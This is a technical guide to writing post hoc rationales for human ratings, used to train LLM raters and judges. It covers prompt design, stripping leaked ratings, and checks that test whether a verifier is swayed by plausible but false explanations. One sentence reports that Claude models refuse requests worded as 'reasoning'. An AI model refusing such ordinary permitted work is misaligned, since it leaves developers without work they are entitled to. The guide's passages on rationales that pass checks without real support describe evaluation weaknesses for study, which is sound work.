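For the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each item three times and threw out the critiques whose scores did not fit the human label. They also dropped items on which all three attempts succeeded, because these were too easy. For some items, the model hardly ever produced the right scores, so they added "hinted sampling", in which the prompt also names the best response. They drew one hinted critique per item and again rejected those with the wrong outcome. On HelpSteer2 data, the hint included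 how strongly the annotators preferred the better response.

Liu and colleagues observed that the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Presumably the model gave the verdict it already had without properly justifying it. The researchers then trained versions of a 27-billion-parameter judge with and without each kind of critique, and measured how often each version picked the best response.

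| Critiques in the training data | Average over four benchmarks | Benchmark with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| Unhinted only | 68.0% | 58.2% |
| Hinted only | 67.4% | 58.6% |
| Neither | 66.1% | 57.8% |

Hinted critiques helped even on their own, and the judge did best with both kinds. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why the unhinted critiques helped more. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had three attempts per item without a hint and only one with it. The last column also fits the shortcut explanation poorly. If shortcuts did most harm on reasoning tasks, hinted critiques should do worst where the answers are checkable, but they did slightly better there than unhinted ones.

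These results support using hinted text, but the hint used to generate a post hoc rationale reveals more. Liu and colleagues' judge was told which response was best but still had to work out the scores. The generator of a post hoc rationale is given the exact score, so it has less to work out and can more easily take shortcuts.

### Wording the prompt

Telling the generator to reason as if it did not know the rating, an obvious way to discourage shortcuts, backfired in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paired each of 10,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a finished answer. A small Qwen3 model then wrote reasoning that led from the question to the answer. The prompt was neutral in one condition, and in another it told the model not to reveal the answer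 until the end.

To see how far the answer steered the writing, they measured how uncertain the model was about each next token with and without the answer in its prompt:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{[:t]})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{[:t]})\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the reasoning and $R_{[:t]}$ the part of the reasoning written so far. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A high value of the full expression means that seeing the answer makes the next words much more predictable.

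The instruction to hide the answer reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. But it raised $\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}}$, and models trained on the resulting text did worse. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking for it.

Asking for an outline first worked better. The model listed steps with labels such as "planning", "inference" and "evaluation", and described each step without giving its result (for example, "calculate the ratio" without the value). It then wrote the full reasoning from the outline. In the most successful version, the researchers first trained a model to write in this format and then used its output as training data. Training on this output led to scores up to 10 points higher than training on text from the prompts that hid the answer.

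Their answers were whole chatbot responses, whereas a rating is a single digit, so the effect may not be the same size for ratings. The advice is still easy to follow. A prompt writer can state the rating openly, ask for the evidence before the argument, and reserve a fixed place for the number so that a script can find it.

Zhang and colleagues ask how one *could* arrive at the rating, which allows that a careful reader might have chosen another, whereas "Why is this story a 2?" invites a defence of the number. The prompt should also ask what separates the rating from those just above and below it. With Claude models, it is safer to ask for an "explanation" than for "reasoning", because the word "reasoning" can trigger refusals.

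Letting the generator decline to explain a rating also helps, because some ratings are mistakes and a generator that must explain every rating will explain those too. But it may decline whenever its own rating would differ from the annotators', which would remove the items that post hoc rationales are meant to recover. A developer should read the refusals before deleting any items.

### The codebook and the number of candidates

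The generator's input should normally include the codebook. A rating of 2 means little without its scale, and the annotators had the codebook when they rated. The HANNA codebook instructs annotators to rate a story that stops mid-sentence as if it had ended just before the unfinished sentence, and to let a poor fit with the writing prompt affect only the relevance rating. A generator without these rules could easily explain the lighthouse story's low engagement rating by its broken ending, which the annotator was told to ignore.

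If the prompt includes the rubric, the generator may copy its wording. For example, "The story has few elaborate elements" repeats HANNA's definition of a 2 for complexity without explaining why this story fits it. Such a sentence is useless for codebook refinement, which aims to find what the rubric omits. The prompt can reduce the problem by requiring details from the text and ruling out rubric phrases as evidence.

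Liu and colleagues drew one hinted critique per item, while Zhang and colleagues generated several explanations. Generating several is useful because the later checks will reject some. But Peng and colleagues found that a visible answer makes each next word more predictable, so repeated runs of one prompt may give near copies. Raising the temperature to vary them is not an option on some proprietary models.

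Changing the prompt is a better source of variety. One run could start from the plot, another from the characters and a third from the places where a reader's attention might drift. A single request for three explanations based on different details takes less compute, because the generator reads the story only once, but the third explanation may rest on weaker reasons. Three candidates is a sensible starting number. If all three fail the later check, the label may be wrong, so it is worth reading the item before generating more.

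### One combined rating or several individual ones

Zhang and colleagues infer reasoning only for each item's combined rating. They suggest that future work could infer it for each annotator separately, to capture a wider range of reasoning and show how people differ.

Workers rated a HANNA story about an exterminator 1, 2 and 3 for engagement. A developer can ask for one explanation of the 2, or for one explanation of each rating. The second option requires three explanations instead of one but may show where readers disagree. With the lighthouse story, a reader who gave a 3 might have found the quarrel about soup funny, while one who gave a 1 might have lost patience during the pantry scene. If readers disagree about humour in many stories, the codebook should state how to count it.

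Individual ratings also make it possible to use the items that Zhang and colleagues discarded because the annotators disagreed too much. But fine-tuning on three explanations that end in three different numbers gives the rater conflicting targets for the same text. If the rater must return one number, using the median is simpler.

Noise is another reason to prefer the median. A single crowd worker's rating of 1 may be a slip or the result of skimming, and the generator will produce a justification for it anyway. As a remedy for new datasets, Zhang and colleagues propose that a model draft several explanations of an annotator's rating and that the annotator pick the one closest to their own thinking. This takes far less effort than writing an explanation, but it doesn't help much with old datasets whose annotators can't be reached.

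### Every item or only the failures

A developer with an open-weight generator can use post hoc rationales only for the items on which forward sampling fails, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. Phan and colleagues start with a hinted rationale for every item. Each time the model reaches the correct answer unaided during training, its new reasoning replaces the stored rationale, so hinted rationales remain only for items the model has not yet solved unaided. This method typically gave higher accuracy than STaR on school mathematics and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

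Training a rater on a mixture of native traces and post hoc rationales could teach it to link a confident style with extreme ratings. A generator that gives most stories a 3 will fail mainly on the 1s and 5s, so the tidy post hoc rationales will cluster at the ends of the scale and the more hesitant native traces in the middle. Counting the two kinds of text at each rating level will reveal this imbalance, and using post hoc rationales for every item avoids it.

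With a proprietary generator, every item needs a post hoc rationale. Having the model rate each item once without the label can still help, because it shows the developer where the model and the annotators disagree. The developer can then generate more candidate rationales for those items and spend more time reading them.

### A prompt and two outputs

The following prompt puts these choices together. The words in braces stand for the developer's own material.

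> An annotator used the codebook below to rate the text below for {criterion}. The rating was {rating} on a scale from 1 to 5. Other careful readers might have chosen differently.
>
> Explain how a careful reader could arrive at this rating.
>
> Start with a list of two to four details from the text that matter for {criterion}. For each one, note in a few words whether it counts for or against the text. Then write a paragraph of about 100 words that weighs these details. Explain what keeps the text above the next lower level and below the next higher one, where those levels exist.
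>
> Follow the codebook's rules on what to ignore, but do not use its wording as evidence. Do not invent details or guess at the annotator's mood. Put the rating on a separate last line.
>
> If you cannot find reasonable support for the rating in the text, write "no case" and explain why in one sentence.
>
> Codebook: {codebook}
>
> Text: {text}

For the lighthouse story and its engagement rating of 2, a good output would look like this:

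> - A letter in a bottle bears Tomas's own name: for
> - Two paragraphs on tins, which never matter again: against
> - A quarrel about soup with Ada, whom we don't know: against
>
> The letter is a strong opening, because somebody must have known that Tomas would be on those rocks. A reader will go on for a while just to learn who it was, so the story does offer something. But the tins reveal nothing about him or the sender, and the quarrel could be about anything. If Ada had recognised the handwriting, the middle would have given us a second reason to read on, and the story would belong one level up. As it is, we wait for the letter and get nothing else.
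>
> Rating: 2

A bad output might read:

> This story deserves a 2 because it is not very engaging. It has some interesting elements but fails to hold the reader's attention. The pacing is uneven, the characters lack depth, and the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence. A more engaging story would have received a higher rating.
>
> Rating: 2

The good output is specific to this story. A reader could disagree with it, perhaps by arguing that the tins show Tomas putting off the letter, and it includes a change that would have raised the rating. The bad output would fit almost any weak story, and it would read just as well with a rating of 1 or 3 instead of 2. Its first sentence is circular, like the rationale about learning science, and its only concrete detail is the broken ending, which doesn't count under the codebook.

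A developer can test the prompt before processing a whole dataset by running it on twenty items with their real ratings, then again with each rating changed by two levels. If the explanations of the false ratings are just as specific and convincing, and the generator rarely answers "no case", the prompt needs more work.

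## Removing the rating from the explanation

The good explanation of why the lighthouse story was rated 2 puts the rating on a separate last line, which a script can easily delete. A generator that knows the rating may also reveal it through its tone, a phrase from the rubric or a remark about the annotator, and these signs are harder to find. Stripping has to remove both the rating line and these signs before a verifier reads the explanation or a rater trains on it.

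### Why leakage matters

When a rater is used, it sees the codebook and the text but no rating. If its training examples begin "This story deserves a 2 because", it learns to write a number first and then justify it, so the reasons can't influence the number. If the examples call the annotator's score fair, it learns to refer to a score it was never given.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) measured a related effect on CommonsenseQA with T5, a small language model. T5 answered 57% of the questions correctly when trained and tested without explanations, but only 31% when trained with crowd workers' explanations in its input and tested without them. The comparison is loose because a rater writes its own explanation, but the result shows how a model can come to depend on text it won't have later.

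A rating that comes after the reasons does no harm in training, since the rater has to end with one anyway. One of the native traces in Zhang and colleagues' paper also states its rating near the end. A developer can therefore remove the rating from the rationale, store it separately and put it back at the end for training.

In the label-recovery check, by contrast, a number anywhere in the rationale makes the check useless, because the verifier can copy it. An explanation that only restates the answer can also pass. One worker's entire explanation for a question about where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop", and the correct option was "discount store". On questions whose explanations, like this one, leaked the answer and added no background knowledge, Sun and colleagues found that T5 got 96% right after training with explanations, compared with 47% for a version trained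 without them.

### Four kinds of leakage

The examples in this table all concern the lighthouse story and its 2 for engagement.

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| The number itself | "The story earns two points out of five." |
| Wording copied from one rubric level | "One or two things are interesting, but no more." |
| Overall praise or blame | "On the whole, this is a dull story." |
| A remark showing that the answer was supplied | "The given score is consistent with the slow middle section." |

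Zhang and colleagues report removing "all explicit rating information". This would remove the number and probably most remarks about a supplied score, but it may leave copied rubric wording and overall criticism. A verifier that has the codebook can match a copied phrase such as "few elaborate elements" to its rating level without considering the story. Some rationales may have passed the check this way, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

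The order of sentences in a rationale can also reveal the rating. The explanations in ECQA, one of the collections Sun and colleagues studied, always discuss the correct option first. After training with only 5% of these explanations, T5 scored 94% on test questions whose explanations kept this order, but 77% when the sentences were shuffled at test time.

The generation prompt for the lighthouse story has a similar weakness. The model has to explain what keeps a text above the next lower level and below the next higher one. There is no level above 5, so the rationale for a 5 lacks half of the comparison, and a verifier could recognise the rating by this gap. Asking for the text's best and worst points at every level would give all the rationales the same layout.

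### Telling the generator not to leak

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the security company CrowdStrike trained to label alerts malicious or benign. The 30-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning before the label. When it got an alert wrong, the researchers followed STaR and had a model explain the human analyst's label. The explanations often resembled "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious".

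In their revised prompt, the researchers list the evidence to examine, such as the command that started the program, the processes that launched it and how common the file is. They forbid phrases like "we are told" and instruct the model to write as if it were working out the answer itself, but to leave out the final label, which they add separately. They also include two worked examples of a good explanation for each label.

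*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt to train models that assign standard codes to descriptions of cyberattacks and software flaws. If none of a model's eight attempts at an item is fully correct, the item is queued for a slowly updated copy of the model. The copy receives the correct code, sometimes with its official definition, and writes four short justifications that end with the code. The prompt forbids any hint that the copy already had the answer. After filtering, the model trains on at most one of these justifications per item, paired with the original prompt, which does not contain the code.

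Such instructions work best for keeping out the rating number and remarks about a supplied answer, because the generator can follow a concrete rule about them. Banning rubric phrases reduces copying. Tone is harder to control, since the generator knows the verdict when it chooses what to mention. Telling the generator to write as if it didn't know the answer could backfire, as a similar instruction did for Peng and colleagues. Neither security team measured the effect of this instruction separately.

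### Searching for telltale phrases

A script can search the rationales for leaks that the prompt did not prevent. Minerva's script rejects any rationale containing a listed phrase or pattern that refers to a supplied label, reference or answer. It also rejects rationales that contain fewer than 100 characters of reasoning, are heavily repetitive, or share too few words with the task and the code's definition.

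A script to remove ratings could look for "2/5", "two stars", "a rating of" and "the annotator". It shouldn't remove every number, because "two paragraphs on tins" is evidence. To find copied rubric wording, it can flag any run of four or more words that also appears in the codebook, although it will miss paraphrases. A word list is a poor way to detect overall blame, since "dull" may describe one scene or the whole story.

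Once the script finds a leak, it should delete the whole sentence or send it to a model for rewriting. Blanking out single words leaves clues, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RORA*, a paper on scoring explanations that leak. For example, in "The opening does ___ hold the reader", the grammar almost forces the missing word to be "not". Models in the paper's pilot experiments learned to use such clues.

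### Rewriting the rationale

A second model can remove leaks that depend on meaning, including paraphrased rubric wording and overall praise or blame. It should see the rationale and the codebook but not the rating, because it might otherwise leak the rating again in new words. It deletes sentences that leak the rating or replaces them with details already in the rationale.

It is better to withhold the story too. A rewriter that can read the story may add its own opinion of it to the explanation. Without the story, the rewriter cannot check whether details are accurate, so the developer needs to do that separately. The developer should also compare the explanations before and after rewriting, because a cautious rewriter may remove every critical remark and leave only a plot summary.

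### Rejecting leaky candidates

When the generator has written several rationales for an item, the developer can discard those that reveal it was given the rating. Khanna and colleagues sampled three explanations for each alert that the classifier got wrong. A larger model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it read as genuine independent analysis, and they kept those that scored 3 or higher. An explanation received a 1 if it mentioned being told the answer, cited no specific values from the alert, or opened with a phrase like "We need to".

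The self-training stage that included this filter raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 76.0%. But the model also trained on its own correct reasoning during this stage, and the researchers did not run the stage without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The filter leaves the verdict in place because the prompt asks for a well-supported conclusion. This suits a classifier that will write its own conclusions, but a verifier could simply read the answer in the conclusion.

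In Minerva, a small text classifier rejects poor rationales that the script misses. Alam and colleagues trained it on rationales with correct final answers, which an LLM judge had labelled good or bad. The judge's first criterion for a bad rationale was leakage. On 12,800 held-out rationales, half of them bad, the classifier wrongly accepted 1,206 bad ones and rejected 1,025 good ones. Of the accepted bad ones, 738 (61%) contained leakage. One sensibly described malware that runs before the operating system starts, then continued, "Considering the provided techniques, the most suitable ID is T1542.003".

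Alam and colleagues also measured what the filters contribute, using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Average score on 12 security benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rationales with all filters | 60.2 |
| Rationales without the text classifier | 57.7 |
| Rationales without any filters | 57.8 |
| Correct answers in place of rationales | 57.8 |
| Neither rationales nor answers | 56.0 |

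Unfiltered rationales were no better than bare answers, and the script's simple checks added nothing without the classifier. Each method was trained only once, and the filters also remove repetitive and unsupported text, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing leakage. Most of the labels are also codes or names rather than ratings, and praise or blame in a rationale reveals little about which code is correct. The one task with a score, grading the severity of software flaws, did not use rationales because the model already received partial credit for near misses.

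Rejection may remove too many items from the ends of the rating scale. Explanations of a 1 or a 5 are often one-sided, so a judge that is strict about tone will reject more of them. The developer should count the rationales left at each rating and generate more where few remain.

### Measuring leakage

The main measures of leakage come from research on the quality of explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that an explanation should help an observer predict a model's answer. An explanation that states the answer would do this perfectly, so the paper's score, LAS, treats leaking and non-leaking explanations separately.

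The observer is a T5 model that tries to predict the answer $\hat y_i$ from the input $x_i$, from the explanation $\hat e_i$, and from both together. An explanation leaks ($k_i = 1$) if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone. Otherwise $k_i = 0$. For each group, with $n_k$ explanations,

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

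Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the observer's accuracy from 40% to 90%. The other ten raise it from 40% to 50%. The overall gain is 46 percentage points, but LAS is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 because it weights the two groups equally.

By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, an earlier collection for CommonsenseQA, leaked the answer. In e-SNLI, where people explained how two sentences relate, about 97% did. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation often points to its answer.

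Sun and colleagues found similar results with human readers, who saw only the explanation and the answer options and picked the correct answer for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA ones. The researchers also sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. About 45% leaked the answer without adding background knowledge, 7% leaked it and added some, and 5% added some without leaking. The remaining 44% did neither, so removing leakage does not guarantee a useful explanation.

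LAS has a weakness that matters for ratings. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. RORA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by training an evaluator to ignore the leaky words:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone, and the researchers calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions. Because a small model can hardly follow an argument, it relies mostly on giveaways. Words with a large average influence count as leaky.
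2. A T5 model fills in the leaky passages again for every possible label. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the correct label stays the same.
3. An evaluator trains on all versions, with a penalty for relying on features that differ between them.

The score is the average amount by which the explanation helps this evaluator:

$$\hat S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

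Here $y$ is the correct label, $x$ is the question, and $r$ is the explanation. $\Phi$ is the evaluator, and $\Theta$ is a model given only the question.

Jiang and colleagues compared RORA with three earlier scores, LAS, RQ and REV, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. RQ is the plain gain in accuracy from an explanation, and REV measures what an explanation adds to a bare restatement of the question and answer. The scores have different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

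| Score | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question restated with its answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |

RQ and REV scored "The answer is True" much higher than the facts that support it, and LAS scored a restatement above the facts. Only RORA ranked both sets of facts first and had scores that barely changed when the answer was added. Its scores also correlated better with people's judgments of individual explanations (0.36, against 0.05 for REV), though 0.36 is still modest.

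RORA scores explanations but does not remove the rating from them, though its first step can help with that. A developer can train a small classifier to predict ratings from the rationales alone, then list the words that most influence its predictions. The list would probably include "captivating" and "forgettable". It might also include "plot", which the developer should keep.

### When a reason is part of the verdict

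Jiang and colleagues describe the leaky and informative parts of an explanation as "deeply entangled". On factual questions, the two are often separable. QuaRTz, for example, pairs questions about physical and other relationships with general statements that do not reveal the answer. In Sun and colleagues' tests, training and testing with these statements raised T5's accuracy from 71% to 82%.

Ratings can rarely be separated so cleanly from their explanations. "The tins tell us nothing about Tomas" is both a criticism of the story and a reason for a low engagement rating. Without such sentences, the rationale would be a plot summary that could lead to almost any rating.

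A workable rule is to keep judgments about particular details and remove judgments of the whole text on the rated criterion. A reader with the story can dispute whether a particular detail matters, but "this is a dull story" gives them nothing specific to check. Sentences that weigh one detail against another are closer to an overall rating, but they are worth keeping if they name the details, because Cao and colleagues found that LLM judges often agree on a response's attributes but differ in how they weigh them.

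A rationale will still hint at the rating after the rating itself is removed. A reader who sees one merit and two complaints will guess that the rating is low, and a rationale that gave no such hint would contain no reasons for the rating. But the reader should still need the story and the codebook to decide between a 1, a 2 and a 3.

### One rationale, before and after

Suppose the generator writes this about the lighthouse story:

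> The annotator's low score is understandable. The letter has Tomas's own name on it, and a reader will want to know who sent it. But the tins in the pantry tell us nothing about him or the sender, and we never learn why he is quarrelling with Ada. One or two things are interesting, but no more. Overall, this is a dull story. The letter alone cannot carry the two scenes that follow it.
>
> Rating: 2

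The prompt put the number on its own line but did not prevent the other leaks. The remaining steps go as follows:

1. The script moves the number to its own field. It finds "The annotator's" and deletes the first sentence. It also flags "One or two things", which matches four words in the codebook.
2. The rewriting model deletes the flagged sentence, since the sentence about the letter already covers the interesting part. It also deletes "Overall, this is a dull story" and keeps the last sentence, which weighs the letter against the two scenes.
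3. A judge that has not seen the rating looks for remaining leaks and for claims that were not in the original. It finds none and accepts the result:

> The letter has Tomas's name on it, and a reader will want to know who sent it. But we learn nothing about him or the sender from the tins in the pantry, and we never learn why he is quarrelling with Ada. The letter alone cannot hold the reader's interest through the two scenes that follow.

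The earlier bad explanation of this story is mostly an overall verdict and general complaints, so the same steps would leave little of it. The judge should reject such a candidate, because more rewriting would only add reasons that the generator never gave.

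## Checking that the explanation leads to the rating

In the label-recovery check, the verifier must predict the human's rating of 2 from the stripped lighthouse rationale. If it predicts a 3, the developer discards the rationale or tries another candidate.

Zhang and colleagues describe this step in half a sentence. They do not name the verifier, give its prompt, or say how close its rating had to be or how many votes it had. These choices determine how strongly a pass shows that the explanation leads to the rating.

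### Setting up the verifier

The verifier can read the rationale alone, or together with the story and the codebook. A test on the rationale alone mostly measures how strongly the wording points to a rating. *READER* (2026) describes a system that detects AI-written text and explains its verdicts. A separate small classifier could predict the verdict almost perfectly from the explanation alone, and still predicted it well after the researchers masked the words "AI" and "human". Such explanations would pass a rationale-only test whether or not they described the text accurately.

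A verifier that is also given the story can detect when the rationale misdescribes it. But the verifier may work out the rating from the story and ignore the rationale, so the developer also needs to know how it rates the story without the rationale.

The closest published parallel is *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), which tried to explain what particular people said in Supreme Court hearings, parliamentary questions, podcasts and Reddit threads. A model saw the conversation and the person's real reply, and wrote four explanations of the reply. A model acting as verifier then received both the conversation and one explanation, without the real reply, and had to predict what the person said. The researchers kept the explanation that led to the prediction closest to the real reply.

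They illustrate the idea with someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but leads more naturally to water, while "I like orange juice" leads to the juice. The example also shows a weakness of the test. The better explanation nearly restates the order, and a rationale that did the same with its rating would be leaking it.

Selecting explanations slightly improved predictions of new replies. Predictions that used the selected explanations as examples beat those that used unselected ones in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. With a judge from another model family, the figure was 52.1%.

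*Recon* also gives a reason to take the verifier from a different model family than the generator, because text that leads one model to an answer may be of little help to another. Explanations that GPT-5-mini had written and selected gave Qwen3-8B a small advantage (52.4%), but those from Qwen3-8B gave GPT-5-mini no significant advantage.

On a five-point scale, the verifier should have to match the rating exactly. If it is allowed to be off by one level, a verifier that always outputs 3 will pass every story rated 2, 3 or 4.

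Requiring a majority of several verifier votes separates strong rationales from weak ones better than a single vote does. Suppose one rationale leads the verifier to the human's rating 60% of the time and a weaker one does so 30% of the time. A single vote passes them at those rates. If three of five votes must match, the stronger rationale passes 68% of the time and the weaker one 16%. If only one of the five must match, the weaker one passes 83% of the time. Testing several candidates also makes it more likely that a weak one passes by chance. With three candidates as weak as this one for the same story, at least one wins a majority 41% of the time.

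### Measuring what the rationale adds

Some stories are so plainly bad that the verifier rates them correctly without help, and any rationale for them will pass. To separate a useful rationale from an easy item, the developer can compare the verifier's probability for the human's rating with and without the rationale:

$$G = \log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the story with its codebook, $y$ is the human's rating and $r$ is the stripped rationale. The numbers below are invented, and all logarithms are natural.

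| Story and rationale | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(y \mid x, r)$ | Gain $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious 1, any reasonable rationale | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The lighthouse story, specific rationale | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| The lighthouse story, generic complaints | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| A story whose rating of 4 surprises the verifier | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The obvious 1 ends with the highest probability, but its rationale added almost nothing. The largest possible gain from a starting probability of 0.90 is 0.11, so a low gain on an easy story isn't evidence of a bad rationale. The surprising 4 has the largest gain, but the verifier would still choose another rating four times out of five. A developer therefore needs both the gain and the match.

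The developer can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight verifier that answers with a single digit. With other models, the developer can estimate them from repeated votes, for example 4 matches in 20 without the rationale and 12 in 20 with it.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, used this score to choose reasoning for a product recommender. GPT-5.4 wrote five pieces of reasoning for each shopper's purchase history. The paper does not say whether GPT-5.4 knew what the shopper bought next. A smaller model then measured how much each piece raised the probability of the real next purchase. The researchers trained recommenders on reasoning chosen by three different rules, followed by the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for video games:

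| Reasoning kept for training | Correct product ranked first | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five at random | 2.4% | 0.0587 |
| The first with a positive gain | 2.5% | 0.0594 |
| The one with the highest gain, if positive | 4.4% | 0.0746 |

NDCG@10 gives credit for ranking the correct product in the top ten, with more credit for a higher place and a maximum of 1. Choosing the candidate with the highest gain improved NDCG@10 by 27% over choosing one at random. Requiring only a positive gain hardly helped, because 94% of candidates had one. The scoring model had been trained on examples with reasoning, so its predictions may have been worse without it, which could explain why so many gains were positive. A fairer baseline for ratings would replace the rationale with neutral text of similar length.

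For ratings, this suggests ranking each story's candidates by gain, as well as rejecting those below zero. But a generator that has seen the rating can also raise the gain by leaking the rating, so the ranking should come after stripping. An unusually high gain is a reason to read the text.

A good score for the whole rationale also doesn't show which sentences contributed to it. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, found that with gpt-oss-120b as the source of training data, nearly half of the generated rationales consisted entirely of useless steps. A developer can delete one sentence at a time and measure the gain again. If the verifier's confidence in the rating of 2 stays the same without the sentence about the tins, that sentence did not contribute to the gain.

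### Rationales for the wrong rating

Suppose a developer tests 100 stories and gets these results (again invented). For the last row, the generator had to explain a false rating, and the count is the number of stories to which the verifier then gave that rating.

| What the verifier reads | Rating it should reach | Stories for which it does |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | The human's | 40 |
| Story and a rationale for the human's rating | The human's | 90 |
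| Story and a rationale for a false rating | The false one | 85 |

A pass rate of 90% looks excellent. The verifier got only 40 stories right without the rationales, so the gap of 50 shows that the rationales change its ratings. Without the last row, the developer would probably accept this result.

The last row shows that the verifier follows almost any argument. If it checked the rationales against the stories, the false ones would succeed far less often. Arguing for the true rating adds only 5 passes, from 85 to 90, and with 100 stories that difference could easily be chance. A pass therefore shows that the text argues for a 2, but it is almost no evidence that the story deserves one. If the false rationales had succeeded for only 30 stories, the same 90 passes would be good evidence.

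This wrong-rating control needs only 100 or 200 stories. The false rationales must come from the same generator and prompt and go through the same stripping. As in the trial of the generation prompt, the false rating should be two levels from the human's, since a careful reader could often defend an adjacent level. If the generator outputs "no case", the false rationale counts as a failure, because the generator might have produced the same output for a mistaken label.

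Real models show this weakness, though less severely than in the example. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plain post hoc justification. The share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell them apart.

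Controls suggest that the content of the explanations misled the judges. Generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 of them stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. The explanations came from GPT-5.4 mini but also misled most judges from other model families, so using a verifier from a different family does not reliably protect against a plausible argument. Neither a warning in the prompt nor having the judge solve the question first helped reliably.

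These judges saw the proposed answer, whereas a verifier has to produce the rating itself, so the size of the effect may differ. The effect also varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, which is a good reason to run the control on several possible verifiers before choosing one.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) calls a justification good if it helps a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and bad if it leads the reader to accept errors. This standard fits ratings well. The label-recovery check alone cannot tell good justifications from bad ones, because it only tests rationales for the rating in the dataset.

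### Which items the check removes

The verifier may misjudge the same items as the generator. If its rating of an item differs from the annotators' and the rationale doesn't change that, the item is discarded, even though the generator had seen the annotators' rating and could explain it.

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 items, forward sampling made sixteen attempts at each item. Suppose the verifier accepts the rationales for 95% of the easiest items, 70% of the middle group and 30% of the hardest.

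| Generator's chance of a match per attempt | Items | With a trace from forward sampling | With an accepted rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 600 | 598 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 168 | 210 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15 | 30 |

The hardest items make up 10% of the data but only about 2% of the forward-sampled set and about 4% of the accepted rationales. The check removed most of the extra coverage of these items that the developer gained by showing the label.

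Selecting which cases to compare can also make an evaluation's results look better than they should. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared rationales that models wrote with and without knowing the correct label. The two kinds were 91.6% similar by one measure of meaning. But the comparison covered only cases in which the model had found the correct label unaided, which are the ones that least need a post hoc rationale.

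A developer can measure this loss by counting accepted rationales separately for items that the verifier rated correctly on its own and items that it rated incorrectly. Loosening the test for hard items, for instance by accepting a rationale with a large gain but no match, would recover some of them. It would also let in more bad rationales, so a person should read any accepted this way.

### Mistaken labels

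Some hard items are hard because the label is wrong. Suppose a tired worker meant to give the lighthouse story a 2 for engagement and clicked 5. The generator might write:

> The pantry scene makes us wait for the letter as Tomas does, and with every tin he counts, we want him to stop and open it. Ada's arrival adds a second mystery, because she seems to know him and we don't know how.

This rationale is specific and doesn't reveal the rating, and its first sentence is a fair reading of the scene. An easily persuaded verifier would raise its rating to a 4 or a 5. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that when models assigned incorrect codes to classroom talk, their rationales were often fluent and complex, so a well-written rationale doesn't indicate that the label is correct.

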